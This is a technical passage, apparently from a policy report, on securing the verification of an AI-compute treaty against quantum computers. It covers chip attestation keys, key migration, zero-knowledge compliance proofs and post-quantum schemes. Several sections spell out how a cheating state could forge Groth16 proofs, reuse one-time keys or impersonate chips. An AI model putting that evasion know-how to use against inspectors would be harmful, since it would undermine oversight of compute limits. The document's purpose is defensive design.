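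A company can accidentally reuse a one-time key if it restores a signing machine from an old backup. Under a treaty, a state that controls the data centre might cause reuse deliberately. It could cut the power before a chip saves its counter, or replace the chip's external memory with an earlier copy, and then collect two signatures from the same key. A tree of Caliptra's size also allows only 32,768 signatures, enough for about 3.7 years of hourly reports.

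LMS is much better suited to signing firmware, because a manufacturer signs few updates and controls the signing machine. Caliptra supports 32 LMS trees for the manufacturer, and CHIPS Alliance recommends creating them on several machines in different places. The manufacturer can then lose one machine without having to restore a backup, which might reuse old keys.

### Storage costs and signing in batches

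Large signatures are cheap to store but would slow archive maintenance. At the tape price that Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite, storing a year of ML-DSA-87 signatures would cost about $213. Replacing the ECDSA signature in a 1,000-byte report with an ML-DSA-87 signature would increase the report's size to about 5,500 bytes. One tape drive would then need about 42 days instead of eight to read thirty years of reports for a hash-tree renewal.

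Certificates could take up more space than the signatures on the reports. A chain of five ML-DSA-87 certificates contains about 36 kilobytes of keys and signatures. If every report included the chain, this would add about 316 terabytes a year. Storing each chain once would take only 36 gigabytes for the whole fleet, plus new certificates after each firmware update. Connections inside the server also need upgrading. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* adds support for larger data transfers to handle post-quantum algorithms.

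Batching reports saves most of the signature storage. A chip can hash a day's 24 reports into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. The fleet then produces 365 million signatures a year, which take up 1.7 terabytes with ML-DSA-87 instead of 40.5. To check one report, the Verifier needs the signed root and up to five hashes (160 bytes). The archive can recalculate these hashes from that day's reports.

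The drawback is that a chip that fails late in the day may leave up to 23 reports unsigned, and an owner could deliberately cause such a failure to destroy evidence. If each report's hash goes into the archive's hourly tree immediately, the owner can't rewrite the report later undetected, although the hash alone doesn't prove that the chip sent the report. The treaty could also count an unsigned day as 24 missed reports, which would give the owner a reason to keep the chip running.

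A data centre could save even more storage by collecting the reports from all its chips and signing one root every hour. A year of ML-DSA-87 signatures from 100 data centres would then take up about four gigabytes. But each signature would show only that the data centre's signing machine had received the reports, and the inspected state might control that machine. Each chip therefore still has to sign its own reports, even if only once a day.

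### Moving a chip to a new key

A chip can move from ECDSA to ML-DSA-87 without leaving its rack, provided that the old key is still secure and new firmware can run the new algorithm:

1. The manufacturer releases firmware that supports ML-DSA-87, and the inspectorate countersigns it.
2. The chip generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The inspectorate sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip puts this number, its serial number, its firmware hash and the new public key into one message, and signs the message with both keys. The old key's signature links the new key to a known chip, and the new key's signature shows that the chip holds the matching private key.
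4. The inspectorate checks both signatures and enters the new key in a register. It signs the entry with its own post-quantum key and includes it in the next hourly timestamp.
5. For a few weeks the chip signs every report with both keys. The inspectorate then revokes the old key for new reports.

The messages for a million chips would total about 7.5 gigabytes. The revocation has to carry a date so that reports timestamped earlier still count as evidence. The inspectorate's countersignature is post-quantum, so the endorsement stays credible even after someone breaks the old key.

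The source of the new key affects both storage and security. The expanded private key for ML-DSA-87 takes up 4,896 bytes, but a chip can recreate it from a 32-byte seed. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft recommends this to save space on small devices. Caliptra derives its ECDSA and ML-DSA keys from the device secret by one-way hashing, so an attacker who calculates the ECDSA private key still can't work back to the device secret or find the ML-DSA key.

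The H100's fused secret is an elliptic-curve private key. If new firmware used it as the seed for an ML-DSA key, a quantum attacker could calculate the fused key from its public key and then derive the same ML-DSA key. The new key would have to come from fresh random numbers, and the chip would need a place to store it while powered off. External memory encrypted with a key derived from the fused one would have the same weakness. Spare fuses could hold the seed, but without a public specification, outsiders can't tell whether the H100 has suitable ones.

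The inspectorate must record every endorsement before a capable quantum computer arrives. If one arrives at the start of 2031, the inspectorate has only the treaty's first two years to finish. If the chips can already run ML-DSA, the best time to do this is at installation in 2029, when inspectors are handling each accelerator anyway.

### After the old key has failed

Suppose the parties wait too long, and in 2031 a state calculates the private key of one of its own chips. On an ordinary computer, it generates an ML-DSA key, writes the message from step 3, and signs it with both the chip's old key and the new one. The message passes all the inspectorate's checks. The state can now sign harmless reports on that computer while the real chip does something else. The inspectorate has certified the new key, and nobody can expose the fraud by breaking it. If the real chip also sends a new key,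 the inspectorate gets two valid endorsements and can't tell which came from the chip.

Certificate authorities are an even better target because each covers many chips. In Nvidia's switch trays, for example, an authority at each manufacturing facility certifies the devices. An attacker who calculated one authority's key could issue valid certificates for chips that don't exist. The inspectorate can prevent this by recording each chip's public key at installation and accepting only the keys on its list. A list of a million P-384 keys takes up 96 megabytes. CHIPS Alliance suggests a similar list for Caliptra's owner-renewable keys, whose certificates nobody can revoke individually.

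With such a list, the attacker has to break the chips' keys one at a time. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so a P-384 key might take about 78 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for a key on a 256-bit curve. A state hiding an illegal training run on 1,000 chips would need about 54 days to recover their keys.

Once the old key has failed, the inspectorate needs another way to identify the chip. One option is physical re-enrolment, in which inspectors from both sides disconnect a server from its network, compare each chip's markings and seals with the installation records, load firmware they have brought and watch the chip generate a new key. With eight chips per server and half an hour per server, re-enrolling a million chips would take about 62,500 hours, or roughly a year for forty teams. A chip's reports would be worth little as evidence until a team had re-enrolled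 it.

Caliptra has a feature for a similar problem, in which someone copied the device secret before the chip reached its buyer. CHIPS Alliance expects the buyer to add 16 bytes of random data to the fuses in a controlled environment and register the resulting key. The buyer must not rely on the identity key alone during registration, because the attacker may have it too. After registration, the buyer should refuse any other key that the identity key endorses. In a treaty, the inspected state is both the chip's owner and the suspect, so the two sides would have to do this together. The fuses have room for only two such additions. On a chip that supports only elliptic curves, the new key would also be vulnerable to quantum attacks.

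Re-enrolment fails completely if the boot code checks firmware only with elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who calculated the manufacturer's signing key could install rogue firmware that faked the procedure in front of the inspectors. Revoking the key wouldn't help, because every other key on the fused list would be just as vulnerable, and no update can change the boot code. The parties would have to replace the chips, which would cost about $31 billion for a million H100s at 2025 prices.

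### A spare hash-based key from the factory

A second identity key, fitted at manufacture and based only on hashes, would give the parties another way to endorse a replacement attestation key. The boot code could derive an SLH-DSA key pair from the device secret, and the manufacturer could give the inspectorate the 64-byte public key. The public keys for a million chips would take up 64 megabytes. The chip would use this key only to endorse a new attestation key, perhaps two or three times in its life, so the slow signing and 29,792-byte signatures would hardly matter. SLH-DSA would be safer than LMS, which relies on a counter that an owner could exploit by resetting it.

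The spare key would allow a remote migration even after the deadline for ECDSA had passed. It would also cover the case where someone breaks ML-DSA. In Caliptra's current design, an attacker with both a quantum computer and a way to break ML-DSA could forge either kind of identity signature, which would leave the chip with no secure way to endorse a new key.

Device-identity standards don't generally provide for a key of this kind. A July 2025 proposal to the IEEE 802 standards committee would add ML-DSA to the committee's device-identity standard, but its proposers did not expect to include SLH-DSA or LMS. SPDM 1.4 does support SLH-DSA, and the IETF draft covers both kinds of hash-based signature on small devices. A treaty could therefore require such a key without a new protocol, although chip makers would have to add the code to read-only memory.

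Firmware needs its own backup signature scheme. Caliptra provides one by combining ECDSA with LMS, which also fits the NSA's preference for hash-based firmware signatures. However, the choice between LMS and ML-DSA may be hard to reverse. The draft says an owner can set it after manufacture, but the manufacturer's list of keys must match a hash fused into the chip at the factory. If that list contains only ML-DSA and ECDSA keys, the chip would presumably reject a list with LMS keys.

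A spare key doesn't protect against physical attack. Someone who extracts the device secret can derive both keys, and a flaw in the boot code could expose both. Storing a separate secret for the spare key would help if an attacker copied only part of the fuse data, but would help little if the attacker opened the chip.

### How much six-year chip lives help

Regularly replacing the chips makes the problem much smaller, as long as the next generation uses post-quantum signatures. If a quantum computer arrives in 2036, after the first generation of accelerators has retired, the parties never need to migrate those chips. If it arrives in 2031, they have to choose between migrating early, carrying out mass inspections and replacing the fleet early.

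The six-year limit may also be hard to keep. A treaty that halts AI progress gives owners less reason to replace working chips, and a limit on chip production would give them a reason to keep old ones. Accelerators bought from old stock in 2034 would serve until 2040. Manufacturers also finalise the boot code well before the chips arrive, so they may have to make the decision for the 2035 generation around 2032.

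Short chip lifetimes limit the damage from a failure of ML-DSA but don't prevent it. If ML-DSA were broken at the start of 2038, the second generation of chips would have three years of service left and would produce about 26 billion reports in that time. A spare hash-based key would let the parties repair those chips remotely.

Retiring a chip doesn't by itself invalidate its certificates. Caliptra sets its identity certificates to expire at the end of 9999, so a verifier that checked only the certificates would accept a new report in the name of a chip scrapped decades earlier. The inspectorate's register therefore has to record when each chip left service, and inspectors have to see the chip destroyed.

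## Moving compliance proofs to post-quantum systems

A signed report shows which chip produced it, but inspectors may also need evidence that a log they can't read complies with a treaty rule. A succinct proof provides this evidence. It is usually much smaller than the log, and the Verifier can check it with far less work than repeating the calculation. A quantum computer would make the smallest kinds of succinct proof easy to forge.

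### How a proof is made and checked

Suppose a training log has three steps, which used 2, 3 and 4 units of computation. The Prover adds a column of running totals, 2, 5 and 9, starting from 0. It then finds a polynomial (a sum of powers of *x* with fixed multipliers) that passes through each column. Here *A*(*x*) = *x* + 1 gives the steps and *S*(*x*) = *x*(*x* + 3)/2 gives the totals. If the additions are correct, *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* − 1) = *A*(*x*) for every value of *x*, including values that don't correspond to any line of the log.

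A cheat who reports a total of 8 needs a different *S*, and the two sides of the equation then agree only at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. The Verifier can pick a random number *r*, ask for *S*(*r*), *S*(*r* − 1) and *A*(*r*), and check the equation once. For a log with a million lines, two different polynomials can agree at no more than about a million points. The arithmetic uses a finite field, where numbers wrap around to zero at a large prime. If the field has about 2¹²⁸ numbers, a cheat has less than a 1 in 10³² chance of escaping detection.

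To prove that the total is below 10²⁴ without revealing it, the Prover writes the gap between the total and the limit as 80 binary digits. It proves that each digit *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Each line of the log needs a similar check, because a cheating Prover could otherwise enter a number just below the prime, which acts like a negative number and lowers the total.

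The check works only if the Prover fixes its polynomials before it learns *r*. It therefore sends a polynomial commitment first, which lets it later prove the polynomials' values at any point. Most systems then calculate *r* by hashing everything the Prover has sent so far. This technique, the Fiat-Shamir method, lets anyone check the finished proof without contacting the Prover. Zero-knowledge systems also add random terms to the polynomials so the values at *r* reveal nothing secret.

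### Where each family gets its security

Pairing-based proofs hide numbers in elliptic-curve points, and recovering a number from its point means solving the discrete logarithm problem. A pairing is an operation that lets anyone check a multiplication of two hidden numbers without learning either. KZG, a commitment scheme from 2010, uses pairings to commit to a polynomial with a single curve point. Groth16, a full proof system from 2016, needs three points per proof. *Bionetta* (2025) uses Groth16 for proofs about image-recognition networks.

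Groth16 and KZG both need a set-up in which somebody chooses secret numbers, publishes curve points made from them, and destroys the secrets. Anyone who keeps the secrets can forge proofs. In a treaty, each side could contribute its own random numbers to the set-up, which is safe as long as at least one contributor destroys its share. Groth16 needs a new set-up for every rule, while one KZG set-up can serve many rules.

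Bulletproofs, published in 2018, rely on discrete logarithms, use no pairings, and need no secret set-up. The Prover commits to a column of numbers and repeatedly folds it in half, so a million entries take about 20 rounds. The proof is only about a kilobyte, but the time to check it grows in proportion to the column's length.

STARKs, also from 2018, rely mainly on hash functions. The Prover calculates its polynomial at several times as many points as it needs and puts the values in a Merkle tree. A procedure called FRI then tests whether the values come from a polynomial of low degree. For example, in 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² + 4*x*³, the even powers have multipliers 3 and 2, and the odd powers have 5 and 4. If the random number for this round is 10, the Prover combines them into 53 + 42*y*, which has half as many terms. The Prover repeats this until one number is left, and the Verifier opens random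 positions in the trees to check the folding.

Lattice-based proofs such as LaBRADOR and Greyhound are smaller than most hash-based ones, at roughly 50 to 60 kilobytes for large statements. They are secure only if short vectors in structured lattices are hard to find. According to The Block, Anthropic's long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics fell after its 2026 results.

| Family | Secret set-up? | Typical proof size | Can a quantum computer forge it? | Does an old proof stay secret? |
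|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based (Groth16) | Yes | 128–192 bytes | Yes | Yes, if the set-up was honest |
| Discrete-logarithm (Bulletproofs) | No | About 1 kilobyte | Yes | Yes, because its commitments hide unconditionally |
| Hash-based (STARKs with FRI) | No | Hundreds of kilobytes to many megabytes | No known way with suitable parameters | Yes, if the design is zero-knowledge and the hash function holds |
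| Lattice-based (LaBRADOR, Greyhound) | No | 50–60 kilobytes | No known practical way | Depends on the design |

### Forging a Groth16 proof

The three curve points in a Groth16 proof contain the hidden numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The Verifier uses pairings to check that

*ab* = *αβ* + *γx* + *δc*

where *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* come from the set-up, and *x* depends on the public statement, which includes the commitment to the log.

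A forger can use the published points for *α* and *β* as *a* and *b*. The products *ab* and *αβ* then cancel, leaving *c* = −(*γ*/*δ*)*x*. The forger now needs only the ratio *γ*/*δ*, which is the discrete logarithm between two published points. Once Shor's algorithm has found that ratio, the forger multiplies the public point for *x* by its negative to get a valid proof without any underlying log. Adding some randomness makes the forgery look like an honest proof.

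An attacker who runs Shor's algorithm once can forge proofs of any statement under the same set-up, whereas forging chip reports takes one run per chip. Breaking a set-up would probably take hours on a machine as fast as the one Babbush and colleagues describe.

Someone with the same quantum computer would learn nothing about the log from an honest Groth16 proof. An honest Prover adds fresh random amounts to *a* and *b*, which makes both completely random whatever the log contains. The equation then fixes *c*. Two different logs that fit the same public statement therefore produce proofs with exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of computing power can reveal which log was used. The forgery also shows this, because someone with the set-up's secrets can make an equally convincing proof without a log, so the proof can't contain information about one.

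This guarantee covers only the proof. If the public statement includes a bare hash of the log, a rival can still test guesses about the log against that hash. A dishonest set-up could also weaken secrecy, so the Prover should check that the published parameters are consistent before using them.

### Soundness and secrecy over time

Suppose the inspectorate accepts a Groth16 proof in 2031 and a quantum computer able to forge such proofs arrives in 2036. Like a signed report, the proof is still good evidence if a timestamp shows that it existed in 2031. Soundness therefore has to hold when the inspectors accept the proof, and matters later only if the date is in doubt.

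A compliance proof must remain zero-knowledge for as long as anyone keeps a copy of it. A proof system that eventually becomes forgeable but never leaks the underlying data is much easier to tolerate than one that stays sound but eventually leaks it.

Repeated proofs can also gradually expose a secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a hash-based system for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Inspectors who requested 3,200 proofs a year about the same committed model would have enough to reconstruct it in about six years. Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

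### Why no commitment is unconditional in both directions

A compliance proof is about committed data, so the commitment also has to stay secure for as long as the proof is needed. No commitment can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power.

A commitment cannot be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. To commit to a record *m*, the Prover combines it with a random number *s* to produce a value *C*. If *C* hides the record unconditionally, then for every other record *m*′, some random number must also produce *C*, or the Verifier could rule *m*′ out. A Prover with unlimited computing power can find that number by trying them all, and then open *C* as *m*′. If instead *C* can never open as two different records, a Verifier with unlimited computing power can try every record with every random number until one pair produces *C*, which reveals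 the record.

Pedersen commitments are unconditionally hiding. A toy version commits to a number *m* by calculating 2*ᵐ* × 3*ˢ* and keeping the remainder after division by 23. For *m* = 4 and *s* = 2, the product is 144, which leaves 6. Both *m* and *s* run from 0 to 10, and each possible *m* has exactly one *s* that gives 6, so nobody can learn *m* from the 6 alone. In this arithmetic, 3 is a power of 2, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3. A Prover who knows this can work out that *m* = 7 and *s* = 3 also give 6, since 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456, which leaves 6.

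In practice, Pedersen commitments use elliptic curves, and finding the secret number that relates their two public generators is a discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who solves it once with a quantum computer can open every commitment made with those parameters as any record. Timestamps don't prevent this, because the commitment really is old and only the opening is false. A state could commit to an illegal training log in 2031 and open the same commitment as a harmless log in 2037.

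The balance between hiding and binding in a hash commitment depends partly on the length of the random number. Suppose a Verifier suspects that a record is one of a thousand files, and the Prover hashed it with SHA-256 and a 128-bit random number. There are about 2¹³⁸ combinations of file and random number but 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so almost certainly only one combination fits, and a Verifier with unlimited computing power could find it. With a 512-bit random number, about 2²⁵⁶ random numbers fit each of the thousand files, so the output reveals almost nothing about which file was hashed if the hash function behaves like a random one. Binding then depends on how hard it is to find a different file and random number that give the same output, and Shor's algorithm doesn't make that easier.

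This second kind of hash commitment suits a treaty best. It gives up unconditional binding, but the parties can hash the data again before a weakening hash function breaks, whereas they can't restore lost secrecy. Storing a separate 512-bit random number for every report in our example treaty would take about 17 terabytes, or roughly one tape cartridge. If the network taps use two hash functions, the random number should be longer, perhaps 768 bits, because the two outputs together reveal up to 512 bits.

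A treaty could choose unconditional binding instead, so that no future discovery would let anyone change old evidence. Elliptic-curve ElGamal commitments have this property, but a quantum computer would reveal everything committed with them, so they would be a poor choice for records that must stay secret until 2084.

### What proofs about neural networks cost

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argue for building verification into chips. They wrote before Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a hash-based, zero-knowledge system, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

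The table compares it with *Sable* and two elliptic-curve systems. The figures for the older zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for zkLLMPoT come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

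| System | Security from | Model size | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Elliptic curves | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, 512 tokens | Elliptic curves | 1.1 billion | 53 seconds | 17.3 MiB | 0.4 seconds |
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | Hashes | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
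| *Sable*, 4,096 tokens | Hashes | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |

The systems ran on different processors, and Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of each operation instead of timing a complete proof. FlashProve's nine seconds is an average, calculated from its speed of 110 tokens a second when it proves many requests together. Even so, the newer hash-based systems have caught up on proving time. Their proofs are larger, however, with FlashProve's about a hundred times the size of zkLLM's. Elliptic-curve proofs can be even smaller than zkLLM's, and *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 6.9 kB per layer for small language models.

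Making hash-based proofs zero-knowledge may take little extra computation. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a method that adds about 3 per cent to the proving work, although outside experts had not yet reviewed the mathematics behind it.

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much processor time as running the model, so proving every reply from a million accelerators is infeasible, but proving a random sample is feasible. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would probably catch at least one. Generating the proofs for those checks would take one H100 about eight hours and produce 60 gigabytes of data, which one 24-thread computer could verify in about 15 hours.

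Current systems prove less than a treaty would need. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists FlashProve's limits: it handles at most 1,024 tokens, it works only with models that activate part of their network for each token, and the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. A state could hide the timing by delivering all its proofs on a fixed schedule.

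FlashProve and *Sable* also prove what an integer version of the model would do, but most data centres run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. In Solberg's tests on a standard set of texts, the integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that an honest operator may therefore be unable to prove a genuine reply, and that this failure leaks information. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring operators to run the integer version. In Solberg's software, the integer version generates text at 79 to 100 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit format, but reads long prompts much more slowly.

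Song instead proposes checking random pieces of the actual floating-point calculation within a small tolerance. But at the default settings, an operator could skip or falsify just under half of the computation every time without detection. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The default check may be good enough for a customer who wants to know which model answered, but a state hiding a violation would exploit such a large allowance.

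Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Their own system instead proves how well a finished model performs on test data that the auditor chooses after the model is committed. This can confirm a claim about the model's abilities, but not how much computation the training used. Proving a sum over a committed log is a far less demanding way to check a limit on computation, provided that the log is complete.

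### How much safety margin hash-based proofs have

Cryptographers usually analyse the Fiat-Shamir method in the random-oracle model, an idealised setting in which the hash function gives a random answer to each new input. In the quantum random-oracle model, the attacker can also query many inputs in one combined quantum state. In 2019 Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner proved that a broad class of hash-based proofs remains sound in the quantum model.

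Their result still allows for Grover-style search, in which a cheat keeps changing a false proof until the hash produces a convenient *r*. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ in the ordinary random-oracle model, so a classical attacker would need about 2¹⁰³ attempts but a quantum attacker only about 2⁵¹·⁵. The quantum search would take 37 days at a billion attempts a second, or 100,000 years at a more realistic thousand a second.

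A treaty that will still be in force when quantum computers arrive should have a larger security margin, perhaps an error probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The Verifier would have to open about twice as many positions, which would make the proofs larger. *Sable* would also need a larger field for some of its random challenges, since the present one has only about 2¹²⁴ elements.

A random oracle is also an imperfect model of a real hash function. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that, for a widely used type of proof, someone can design a malicious program whose false results the Verifier will accept, whichever hash function the system uses. This does not affect ordinary programs, but rival states should each review every program whose results they will accept.

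The FRI test has lost some of its expected security margin. When the Prover calculates twice as many values as it needs, the best proven analysis gives about half a bit of security for each position the Verifier opens, so reaching 100 bits takes about 200 openings. Many designers assumed a full bit per opening, and therefore only 100 openings, based on a conjecture about how errors spread when the Prover combines polynomials. In November 2025, Diamond and Gruen and, separately, Crites and Stewart disproved the strongest form of that conjecture. Nobody used the results to forge a proof in a deployed system, but they remove the justification for the smallest proofs. Solberg already uses proven bounds, and Song uses an even more cautious analysis.

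The choice of hash function carries a separate risk. SHA-256 shuffles bits, which is fast on a processor but takes tens of thousands of equations to describe inside a proof. Poseidon, a newer hash function designed for proofs, uses additions and multiplications in a finite field and takes only a few hundred. This simple algebra may also help an attacker, who can try to solve the equations directly. Cryptographers have also had far less time to test Poseidon than SHA-256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model improved the known attacks on Poseidon by a factor of less than ten, which doesn't threaten its use but shows that the analysis isn't finished.

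Older, conventional hash functions such as BLAKE3 are becoming fast enough to use inside proofs. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block for the main part of proving a BLAKE3 calculation. At that rate, a log with a million 64-byte lines would take about three seconds, plus the time to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg has not measured. A large proof can be compressed by proving that it passes verification, and this would take several times less computation with an algebraic hash like Poseidon. That saving matters for a blockchain that stores every proof permanently, but an inspectorate can easily store large proofs and should prefer the older functions.

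### Changing proof systems during the treaty

The simplest plan is to start with hash-based proofs in 2029. If the software for them isn't ready, the parties might begin with Groth16 and switch to them later. Even a treaty that starts with hash-based proofs should prepare to switch proof systems, because researchers may find weaknesses in FRI or in a hash function.

Engineers first have to rewrite the circuits, the sets of equations that describe each treaty rule. Groth16 commonly works with numbers of about 255 bits, while many hash-based systems use 31-bit fields for speed. In the field *Sable* uses, numbers wrap around at 2,130,706,433, so a total of 2,130,706,440 would look like 7. Engineers therefore have to split a total near 10²⁴ into several smaller numbers and add equations for the carries. One missing check would let a cheater hide computation.

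The verification software also needs independent review. FlashProve comes with formal proofs of its protocol in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Each side in a treaty should write its own verifier and compare the results on valid and deliberately false proofs.

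For a year or so, the Prover would then produce both an old and a new proof of every statement, using the same committed log. The inspectorate would accept a statement only if both proofs pass, so a cheat would have to break both systems. Any disagreement between the proofs would reveal a mistake in one of the circuits or verifiers. Using two proofs increases the risk to secrecy, however, because a rival who has both needs to extract data from only one. The parties therefore have to be satisfied that the new system is zero-knowledge before the double proving starts.

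Old statements may also need new proofs, because a timestamp doesn't help if the circuit had a mistake or someone had secretly broken the proof system before the inspectors accepted the proof. Nobody can convert an old proof into a new one, because a zero-knowledge proof doesn't contain the log. The Prover has to run the new software on the original log and the random numbers used in its commitments.

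The schedule below assumes that the treaty starts with Groth16 and that states may normally delete logs after five years.

| When | Proofs of new statements | Old statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2029–2032 | Groth16 | States keep logs for five years |
| 2033 | Groth16, while engineers test the hash-based circuits | States stop deleting logs and commitment random numbers |
| 2034 | Both kinds, and both must pass | States prove the statements from 2029 to 2033 again |
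| From 2035 | Hash-based only | States may delete a log after its five years, once the inspectorate has accepted the new proof |

Re-proving old statements takes little computing. If 100 data centres each prove one statement a day, they produce about 182,500 statements in the first five years. At 100 seconds each, ten graphics processors could prove them all again in about three weeks. Missing data would be a bigger problem. If states kept deleting logs until the start of 2035, they could not re-prove anything from 2029.

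The deadline for re-proving depends on which type of commitment the state originally used. If it used Pedersen commitments, it has to make a new hash commitment to each log and prove that the old and new commitments contain the same data. The inspectorate must accept that proof before a capable quantum computer exists. After that, the state can open the old commitment as any log it likes, so even a sound new proof wouldn't establish what the original log contained. If the state used hash commitments, it can produce a convincing new proof in 2040 or later, as long as the hash function is still secure and the log still exists.

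Hash-based proofs also have to stay hash-based until they reach the inspectors. Blockchain systems often shrink a large hash-based proof by wrapping it in a Groth16 proof, which shows that the original passed verification. The Groth16 proof is only a few hundred bytes long, but a quantum attacker could forge it without producing a valid hash-based proof. A treaty archive would save little storage by wrapping its proofs and should require the originals.

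## How far the post-quantum replacements can be trusted

Nobody has proved that any post-quantum scheme is secure. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), lattice schemes are considered quantum-resistant because decades of study have found no quantum algorithm that does meaningfully better against them than ordinary methods. The other replacements rest on the same kind of evidence. In our example treaty, the parties have to rely on this evidence for 25 years for each confidential record, which means until 2084 for the last ones. AI models are now also being used to search for attacks.

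### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on "learning with errors" (LWE), a problem that the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are *s* = 3 and *t* = 5, and the arithmetic wraps around to zero at 17. The owner publishes two equations:

4*s* + 7*t* = 14

9*s* + 2*t* = 2

The correct right-hand sides are 13 and 3, but the owner has changed each by 1. Anyone who solves the published equations exactly gets the wrong answer, *s* = 5 and *t* = 4. Solving them requires multiplying and subtracting, which enlarges the small errors until they obscure the correct values.

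A sender can still use the equations to encrypt. Adding them gives 13*s* + 9*t* = 16. To send a 0, the sender leaves the right-hand side at 16. To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to get 24, which wraps around to 7. The owner calculates 13 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 84, which wraps around to 16, and subtracts this from the number received. A result near 0 means 0, and a result near 8 means 1. An attacker can break this toy version by trying all 289 possible secrets, but ML-KEM-1024 has 1,024 secret numbers.

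Solving LWE amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) illustrates a related problem with a lattice built from the points (101, 19) and (235, 44). Adding and subtracting copies of these two points produces every other point, and the problem is to find one near (0, 0). Seven copies of the first minus three of the second gives (2, 1). This is easy in two dimensions, but for unstructured lattices with a thousand dimensions, the best known methods take time that grows exponentially with the dimension, even on a quantum computer.

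In an unstructured lattice scheme such as FrodoKEM, the multipliers are independent random numbers. A structured scheme arranges them in blocks. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. If the first row is (4, 7, 1, 9), the next is (−9, 4, 7, 1), so one row determines the whole block. The Ring-LWE problem uses a single block, and Module-LWE uses a grid of them. ML-KEM-1024 has a four-by-four grid, so 4,096 numbers determine a table of more than a million. Its public key takes 1,568 bytes, compared with 21,520 for the largest version of FrodoKEM, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

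### Codes, hash functions and a ranking

Code-based encryption dates from 1978, when Robert McEliece proposed hiding a message behind deliberate errors. The recipient publishes an error-correcting code but keeps its fast decoding method secret. The sender encodes a message and flips some of the bits, which only the recipient can efficiently correct. The modern version, Classic McEliece, has public keys of up to 1.4 megabytes. HQC, another code-based scheme, uses repeating patterns to make its keys much smaller, as ML-KEM does. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

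Hash-based signatures date from the late 1970s too. They need no algebraic structure, and almost every other signature scheme also relies on a hash function. But nobody knows a practical way to build key establishment from hash functions alone. Treaty signatures can therefore avoid lattices and codes, while public-key encryption still has to rely on one or the other.

The ranking below is a judgement based mainly on age and scrutiny.

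| Rank | Basis | Schemes | First proposed | Record against attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash functions | SLH-DSA, LMS, XMSS | 1979 | Older functions such as SHA-1 failed in stages | Signatures only, and SLH-DSA's are large |
| 2 | Unstructured codes | Classic McEliece | 1978 | Researchers broke the original key size in 2008, but larger keys restored the margin | Public keys of 0.26–1.4 megabytes |
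| 3 | Unstructured lattices | FrodoKEM | 2005 | Gradual improvements have forced larger keys | Public keys of 10–22 kilobytes |
| 4 | Structured lattices | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | 1996 for the first such scheme, about 2012 for Module-LWE | Quantum attacks on the simplest structures, and a theoretical one on others in 2026 | Small and fast |
| 5 | Structured codes | HQC | 2016 | No serious break, but less study | Public keys of 2–7 kilobytes |

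Unstructured lattices are newer than structured ones but rank above them, because any method for general lattices also works on structured ones of the same size. Even so, Bambury, Kim and colleagues say in *Adelic reduction of module lattices* (2026) that structured lattices have been extremely resistant to thirty years of attempts to exploit their structure.

### How earlier schemes failed

In 2022, attacks that ran on ordinary computers broke two candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 based on quadratic equations, was one of three signature finalists. In February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a key establishment scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, came from a design published in 2011. In July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest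 version in about an hour on one processor core, using a theorem from 1997 that earlier analysts of the scheme had overlooked.

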